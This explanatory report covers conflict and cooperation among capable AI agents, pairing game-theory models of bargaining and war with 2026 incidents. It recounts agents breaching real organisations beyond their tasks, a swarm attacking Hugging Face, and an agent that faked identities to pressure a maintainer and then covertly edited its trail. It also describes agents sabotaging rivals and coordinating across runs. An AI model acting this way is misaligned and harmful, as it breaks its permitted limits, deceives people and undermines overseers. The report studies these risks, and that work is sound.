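# Many capable AI agents with conflicting goals: how they compete, how they cooperate, and what research is needed

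## The situation: many agents, incompatible goals, limited power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts or money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A language model that only answers questions about flights becomes an agent when a travel firm gives it a browser, a payment card and the task of getting forty people to Lisbon by Thursday. Such agents have begun to interact in shared codebases, markets and group lunch orders, and their principals do not all want the same thing.

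Three conditions define the scenario, and the first is that there are many agents. Software is easy to copy, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances. There may still be only a few kinds of agent, since a thousand agents may run on three or four models.

The agents' goals cannot all be met, but the agents need not be hostile to each other. For example, two agents have incompatible goals if each must book the only hall in town for the same evening.

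Each agent can overpower a small entity (a company, project, local authority or similar body with limited means of defence), but none can defeat a state. Overpowering an entity means getting one's way despite its resistance, for instance by taking over its systems, draining its accounts or forcing a decision on it. A state can respond by seizing data centres, cutting network links and arresting the agent's principals. Agents with this level of power are sub-superintelligent, meaning that they equal or exceed skilled people at many tasks but cannot outmatch a state or humanity as a whole.

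The minimum capability that the scenario assumes is plausible. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems), recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, those agents acted as a swarm, which is a group that shares information and works towards a common goal without a fixed hierarchy. The scenario limits what a single agent can do and leaves open what a coalition could do.

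### Where incompatible goals come from

The most obvious source of conflict is that agents have different principals. A landlord's agent and a tenant's agent negotiating the rent will disagree even if each obeys its principal perfectly. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments with simulated users and everyday tasks, where agents had to share something such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Clashing interests probably do not explain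 the whole loss, though. Stopping agents from placing the food order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than a simple rerun did, and it would have helped little if the only problem were that people wanted different food.

Incompatible instructions can also come from a single principal, because delegation creates sub-agents whose goals can conflict. This often happens in organisations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of a large company whose chief executive has to earn money and, to stay competitive, must run many specialised departments.

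An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) isolates the mechanism. The researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to migrate a shared Python backend (the server side of an application), each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose and began to sabotage them in return. The same conflict could arise whether the instructions came from one person or several, but a single person would have the authority to settle it by picking the language. In some runs the agents agreed to a truce and asked for a human to intervene, but a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent would have no common superior to ask.

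Agents can also acquire goals that nobody intended, either in training or partway through a task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity evaluation, but by Anderson's account the swarm's goal became to get the answers. He calls this kind of misalignment context-dependent because the unwanted goal appears in particular circumstances and the agent does not carry it from task to task. OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with fewer refusals, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that agents that imitate and react to one another might also collectively develop goals that none of them started with, though this is still a conjecture.

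Agents with unintended goals do not necessarily conflict with each other. The OpenAI agents arrived at the same unintended goal and helped each other pursue it. That goal brought them into conflict with their principal and an outside company.

### Between a single dominant system and a team under orders

Much writing on AI risk concerns one system coming to dominate the world, often called a singleton or unipolar outcome. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows the term to mean having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by an opponent. No agent in the present scenario comes close to meeting that definition, because a state always has a move that the agent cannot counter.

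The usual alternative is a multipolar outcome, with several powerful systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes many misaligned systems of comparable capability that compete and coordinate in complex ways. It counts permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe whether one system or many cause it. *The polarity problem* argues that several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. The scenario most similar to ours is in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), where AI systems have different goals, each holds only part of the power over the world, and none can destroy or control another. In our scenario, agents may well be able to disable one another, and there are also states that stand above them all.

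This situation is best understood as an intermediate case. It involves more conflict than a scenario with a single AI system, and each agent has far less power than in a multipolar scenario with several superintelligences. Conclusions about those scenarios do not automatically apply here. For example, even if several superintelligences would hold each other in check, ten thousand capable but limited agents might not. It is also unsettled whether a network of limited agents could form a general intelligence that none of them has alone, which some researchers call patchwork AGI.

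Agents in such a world can cause harm without seeking power. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) illustrates this with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A large internet provider fails, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers from rival firms. The rivals' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock new customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Every agent does its job throughout. The story does not show how likely such a failure is, but it describes a disaster with no malicious agent, a kind that is easy to overlook because people usually picture a malign superintelligence.

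The scenario also differs from the orchestrated teams of agents that companies run today, in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, hands the pieces to subagents and collects the results. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs. They stumble when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank among them. An orchestrated team can still be dangerous. Anderson relates that GTG-1002, a hacking group, used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude instances carry them out. But that team served one principal, and nothing in the account suggests that its members were at odds. Official guidance has started to separate the cases too. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls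 for multi agent systems* (2026) gives agents "under singular governance" their own chapter.

Evidence is mixed on how much a chain of command helps. When Anthropic had swarms build a computer game and appointed one agent as chief executive, the appointment made little difference and the games were still bad. But Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. One possible explanation is that the game builders already had a common goal and lacked taste, which a hierarchy can't supply, whereas a leader has decisions to make when agents share a budget.

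Agents can keep habits they learned in a team when they act outside it. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator played an important role in making the agents that attacked Hugging Face defer to other agents.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can describe these situations compactly. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by how well it serves an agent's goal. It need not be money, and it does not imply that the agent has feelings. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice.

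Suppose agents A and B have different principals but use the same booking service, which slows down under heavy traffic. Each agent can cooperate by keeping its requests to a reasonable rate, or defect by flooding the service. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

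If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays A more either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game, although both would do better at 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers matter less than their order, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. (A further property matters when the same agents meet repeatedly: if they take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation.)

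An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not on the frontier.

The dilemma is a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a constant-sum game, such as two agents dividing a fixed prize, whatever one side gains the other loses, so they have nothing to cooperate about. Incompatible goals do not by themselves make a game constant-sum. Three agents that each want the backend written in a different language cannot all get their way, but all three fail if their fighting keeps it from running, and this shared interest leaves room for agreements.

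One family of arguments about AI risk has the same structure as this table. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* collects cases in which competition pushes everyone towards a result that nobody prefers. For example, a firm that switches to a less harmful but more expensive pesticide loses sales to one that does not, and better tools for finding cheap, untraceable pesticides would make this problem worse. AI Impacts also records two objections. The first is that nobody knows of a case in which such dynamics went badly enough to threaten humanity. The second is that AI might weaken these dynamics as easily as strengthen them, for example by giving rivals better information about who is ahead in an arms race.

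### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify what can go wrong among agents into three failure modes, based on whether the agents have the same goal and whether cooperation is desirable in the setting.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate although the agents share a goal. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, provided everyone uses the same side. For a case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Without this training, the models failed to let the ambulance through in 2 of 40 simulations. With it, they failed in 31 of 40. The models are old and the set-up is small, but the result shows that agents with the same goal can fail because they have learned incompatible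 rules.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because agents have different goals. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. This is slightly convenient for one user, but if everybody does it, restaurants appear fully booked while their tables sit empty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that is off the Pareto frontier, which includes wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. Under this definition, the cell with payoffs 5 and 0 in the payoff table above is not conflict, because it lies on the frontier, even though A has exploited B. An agent that quietly strips a small company of its assets might therefore not count as being in conflict with it.

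Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted because it harms outsiders or breaks the rules the agents work under. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust prices automatically, and in markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28%. In the table, this corresponds to the sellers moving from 1 each towards 3 each. Motorists, whose payoffs the table leaves out, paid for the higher margins. The same outcome in the table can therefore be good or bad, depending on how it affects people outside the game.

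Better models should miscoordinate less, because they should be better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Greater capability probably won't reduce conflict and collusion, and may make them worse, because the agents' goals are themselves at odds with the desired outcome.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' exact incentives:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows what another does not, which makes room for deception and for honest misunderstanding.
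- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in who connects to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices can favour agents that behave badly.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops that are dangerous and hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit both sides, while believable threats make extortion easier.
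- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless parts can have goals or abilities that no part has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create vulnerabilities and forms of attack that a single agent does not.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. They deliberately leave out risks that would arise in much the same way with only one AI system, and they say almost nothing about the benefits of having many. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language models in simulated markets, restates it in full.

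When the taxonomy appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short summary of it, noted that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. Eighteen months later, Anderson described three serious incidents: the Hugging Face attack, the GTG-1002 campaign, and a UK government test in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. In all three, the problem was cooperation between agents. There is less evidence of conflict between agents, and it comes mainly from experiments, although Anthropic says it modelled its test with the three languages on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments.

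## What agents at this level can and cannot overpower

The scenario assumes that a single agent can overpower a small entity. The events of 2026 only partly support this, since agents broke into many organisations but did little once inside. Harm to an organisation, such as a dental practice with twelve staff, comes in four degrees. An agent breaches the practice when it gets into systems or data it has no permission to use, such as patient files. It disrupts the practice when it stops some of the work, for instance by deleting next week's appointments. It controls the practice when it can decide what the practice does, such as whom to pay, and the owners cannot simply overrule it. It destroys the practice if the practice can never reopen.

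These harms need not come in that order. For example, an agent can disrupt the practice without breaching anything, by filling the booking page with fake appointments. Control and destruction clearly count as overpowering, and serious disruption may. A breach that nobody notices does not, because nobody resists it.

Breaches are well documented. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The known disruption is minor. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relayed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The closest case to agents taking control is the hijacking of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents, though this is far less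 than running the organisation behind the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the European Commission of the incident.

No agent destroyed an organisation in any of the incidents described here. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the incidents happened during tests, and criminals who ruined a firm with an agent would have no reason to announce it.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

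The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure what an agent can do to a company's network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that includes scouting the network, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

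AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that this network has no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The network's designers also planted the weaknesses that make up the attack route. A completed run therefore shows that an agent can get through a small, vulnerable network when nobody is defending it.

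The table below combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Cooling Tower is a range built around industrial control equipment, and Zero Energy is a hardened company network.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
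| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all that ran to completion |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | all that ran to completion |

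The Zero Energy results, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, are the most informative of the set because the range addresses some of the objections to The Last Ones. Zero Energy has security software on its machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, and AISI planted no route through it. The agents started without any login and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers. They did so by experimenting and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of a single run.

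However, the test conditions favoured the agents. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows. A misconfigured router let the agents skip the outer machines they should have had to break into first. No person or AI system responded to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

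The lack of defenders in the test should reassure a bank more than a dental practice, which has no security team to evade, so in this respect the test is more realistic for small organizations than for large companies. Haigh also remarked that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The misconfigured router matters more because it gave the agents part of the way in, although small firms misconfigure routers too.

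Agents also succeed less often against harder targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, tested GPT-6 Astra on security challenges that used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent may be able to break into many small firms but not the particular one it needs.

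Controlling a firm's network also doesn't by itself give an agent control of the firm. Tests on cyber ranges end once the agent reaches its target, but a real firm could then disconnect its machines, call its bank and restore its files from a backup, if it noticed in time and had a backup.

### The three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 the company reviewed, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models were playing capture the flag in a test environment supplied by Irregular. Their task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

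Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and in four runs it took login details from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it continued after recognising that the company was real.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. One of the systems belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. Mythos 5 had never targeted this company, but it collected the company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped on its own when it worked out that the company was real.

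Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached before publishing had noticed anything. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The Mythos 5 run also shows where such an agent can get stuck. To upload its package, it needed an email account, which required a phone number. Although the agent could get into a security company, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number and they all failed. It then found an email provider that did not require one. Agents whose principals give them a budget will not have trouble paying for a number.

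### The three companies entered by a Gemini model

In May 2026, a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during another test run by Irregular, again through an unintended internet connection. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had told the model to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini worked out a password and got into the real company's service. In two other runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them.

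Google says that Gemini stopped each time once it identified the systems as real, and that the companies came to no harm. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Google notified the companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. But it saw no need to tell the public, and confirmed the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. The companies remain unnamed, so Google is the only source for the claim that they suffered no harm.

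### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given a harmless task, researching medical spending, to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts that it then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

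The portal's operator, Services Australia, did not know about this for almost twelve weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident as low in impact and took the portal offline that evening as a precaution. That shutdown was the only known disruption. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

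### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the filters that their developers use to block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so there were fewer independent cases than actions.

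That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within about an hour. They found no resulting harm in the real world, though they judged that several attempts had only narrowly failed.

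Some of the prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge legitimately. This explains only part of the behaviour, since the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed.

This is the only case of the four where a person at the target is known to have resisted the agent, and the agent lost. The breached organisations did not resist because, as far as anyone has reported, they did not know they were under attack. So there is strong evidence that agents can get past a small entity's unattended defences, but hardly any that they can beat its staff once the staff are paying attention. The break-in at Hugging Face went further, but a swarm carried it out.

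None of the agents tried to keep control of the organisation it attacked either. Their goal was to get a flag or a statistic, and the organisation was an obstacle to that. An agent whose goal required it to run a company, or to put one out of business, would have used its access differently, and we can't tell from these cases how well it would have done.

### What a state has that a company lacks

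The Medicare breach shows why getting into part of a state is very different from overpowering it. Services Australia could switch off the portal, and even began planning to retire it, because a statistics service is a small part of what the agency does. A firm whose only product was that portal would have had to shut down. The Australian Signals Directorate also helped the agency by joining the investigation and contacting OpenAI directly. Because of this redundancy, when one part of a state fails, other parts keep working and some of them help it.

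A state can also make new law, while a breached company can complain to the developer or sue under existing law. Australia set up a task force, began to examine whether the breach was illegal and considered making it compulsory to report such breaches. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon flew in from the United States and began his evidence to the inquiry by apologising. The European Union already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two.

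A company can disconnect its own machines but not the attacker's. If that is not enough, a state can send police to seize the attacker's machines, order network operators to block their traffic, or have their electricity cut off. An agent can copy itself to another server, but it will run out of servers if a determined government controls the territory where the servers are.

These powers are weaker when the agent runs in another country. If the agent runs on machines in California, Australia can block its traffic and ask the US government for help, but cannot send in the police. In September, the signals directorate had to wait five days for a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to appear before the inquiry.

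States are also slow. The agent got into the portal within about an hour. The Australian Prime Minister's office learned of it three months later, nine days after OpenAI's email. A state wins despite its slowness because it will still be there when it reacts. This works against an agent seeking statistics, but it would work less well against one that could do lasting damage in an afternoon, for example to a power grid. None of the incidents tested this.

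The line between firms and states is blurred, because a state is made up of organisations, many of them no better defended than a company. OpenAI's agents reached at least five Australian government websites. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. When AISI, which specialises in AI security, had models examine its own live systems, several of them found and exploited critical flaws that it had not known about. None of this put a state in danger. But a town council is small, even though it is part of the state, and an agent that controlled its payments would have overpowered it in the full sense.

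Whether agents can overpower an organisation therefore depends on whether it can keep operating after losing some of its systems. A large cloud provider probably can, but a very small state might not. A larger state would be in danger if it lost many agencies at once, or one that all the others depend on. Whether many agents together could cause such losses, when no single agent can, is a separate question.

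### How soon many people could run such agents

The strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own servers. This lets developers monitor how people use the model, block some requests and ban users. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer cannot take it back. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how soon these abilities will spread beyond a few companies and their customers.

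AISI measured this lag for cyber skills in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open-weight models were therefore four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure is more relevant for an agent carrying out a whole attack, although it rests on fewer tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months before it.

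AISI's first model to complete The Last Ones was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due between August and November. Counting from AISI's 28 September post on GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model that can likewise take over a hardened but unattended network would be due between late January and late April 2027. These dates are guesses, and AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that began in April 2026.

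Cost will not stop many people. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model is also the weakest, but its user can afford many failed attempts. Built-in refusals barely hindered AISI, and anyone who has the weights can often train them out.

Defenders can also use the lag. For several months they have access to better models than most attackers, which AISI regards as time to find and fix weaknesses. Large software companies are well placed to do this. A small entity depends on those companies for updates, which it then has to install, so it will probably gain least from the head start.

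The spread of open-weight models would also remove the way most of these breaches were found. The victims rarely noticed them, and developers found them by searching their own records. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its search. When an agent runs on a private server, only the person who set it to work has records to search.

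## How conflict between agents starts and escalates

Incompatible goals alone do not explain why agents fight. Suppose two agents with different principals share a server and each wants all of its processor time. Each can try to shut down the other's programs until one gives up. But whoever wins, the fight uses up processor time and may damage the server, so both would have done better to reach the same result without fighting.

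Wars between states pose the same puzzle. An explanation of war has to show what prevents the two sides from making a deal that spares them the cost of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found that most of the standard explanations don't do this. For example, no world government stops states from attacking each other, and each side may expect to gain more from a war than it will cost, but neither fact rules out such a deal.

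### Fearon's bargaining model

Let the prize be worth 1, and let x be the share that goes to A, so B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, so the expected payoff from a fight is p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B.

A prefers a deal if its share x is larger than p − c_A. B prefers a deal if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently, if x is smaller than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the fight, so a deal that both prefer exists whenever fighting has a cost.

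For example, suppose p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If A takes 60% of the processor time and leaves B the rest, each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

The range of deals that both agents prefer to fighting depends on how much they would lose by fighting, relative to the value they place on the prize. If two agents care little about who gets the server, the losses from even a small fight are large compared with what they could win, so the range is wide. The range is narrow if the agents ignore the damage they do. Fearon deliberately left out wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while their citizens bear the losses, but AI agents may often be in the same position as those leaders. An agent instructed only to finish a job may give no weight to its principal's computing bill.

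### Wrong estimates and bluffing

Now suppose B wrongly believes that A's probability of winning is only 0.3. B then expects to get 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, so it will let A have at most 0.4. A still wants at least 0.5, so the bargain fails.

If B had made a smaller mistake and put A's chances at 0.45, it would have conceded up to 0.55, and the two could still have settled between 0.5 and 0.55. The bargain fails only when the gap between their estimates is larger than the total cost of the fight. Here the gap is 0.3 and the total cost is 0.2.

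A could tell B how strong it is, but B would have no reason to believe it, because A would also claim to be strong if it were weak. Fearon shows that, in his model, announcements requiring no sacrifice do not change the risk of war, because each side would announce whatever got it the better deal. A side can be more convincing by doing something a weaker side would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, but this can itself make war more likely.

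Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An agent that has found a security flaw in a rival's server has the same problem, because the rival can fix the flaw after seeing it demonstrated.

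Even agents that agree on p can end up fighting. Keep p at 0.6 and A's cost at 0.1, but suppose A does not know B's cost, which has a 60% chance of being 0.3 and is otherwise 0.1. B would accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore gets A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is more than 0.7, so A does better to demand 0.9 and accept a 40% risk of a fight.

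### Promises that an agent would later break

Sometimes both agents can see a deal that would benefit them, but one would have reason to break it later. Suppose control of the server is worth 1 a week and the agents value each week at 90% of the week before, so that holding the server forever is worth 10. B has a 60% chance of winning a fight today, but an upgrade to A will cut this to 20% next week. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 1.

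If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole server this week, which is worth 1. From next week, a fight would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, and A will concede no more than that. B values next week's payoffs at 90% of this week's, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and B attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent split of the server, with 55% for B and 45% for A, but nothing would force A to keep that promise after the upgrade.

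This is Fearon's account of preventive war. B may start a war just because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't fear that A will attack it later.

If an agent learns that its rival is about to switch to a newer model, it may have a reason to attack before the switch. AI models improve in jumps large enough to create this problem, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened network shows.

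Powell (2006) traces several breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. Some of these shifts occur because the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as in the Munich crisis over Czechoslovakia. Administrator rights on a shared server are also a source of power, so an agent that gives them up in a compromise will be weaker in every later dispute.

### The advantage of striking first

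Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as before. A will keep the peace only if its share is larger than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B only if A's share is smaller than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No share meets both conditions. In general, if p_f is A's chance of winning when it attacks first and p_s is its chance when B does, no peace can hold once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B.

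Both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting, but each would be tempted to break them with a surprise attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter either of them from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Fearon doubts that an advantage for the attacker has often been enough to cause a war by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks such an advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and makes the other problems harder to overcome.

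Software agents may be more vulnerable to surprise attacks than states are. A country usually still has an army after the first day of a war, but an agent may be unable to respond once a rival has deleted its account. Backups and a second way into the system would make a first strike less decisive.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes are not as easy to share as processor time. If several agents want the town's only hall on Saturday evening and just one can have it, there may be no share between 0.5 and 0.7 to offer.

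Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war but finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell likewise argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. If A's chance of winning a fight (p) is 0.6 and fighting costs each agent 0.1, a draw that gives A a 60% chance of the prize is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more than each would expect from fighting. However, the loser of the draw then has to give up the prize without fighting, so the agents again need a promise that both will keep.

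Compensation may be harder to arrange between agents than between states, because states care about many things and can trade one for another. An agent told to rewrite a program in the Rust programming language has no use for money or a half-rewritten program, unless it knows that its principal would accept either instead.

### Anthropic's experiment with three languages

The most direct evidence of how agents behave in such a conflict comes from Anthropic's August 2026 test. Three instances of one Claude model each had to migrate the same backend to a different language: Go, Rust or TypeScript (TechRadar, *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*). Each agent worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend was on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested and watched what the agents did over four hours.

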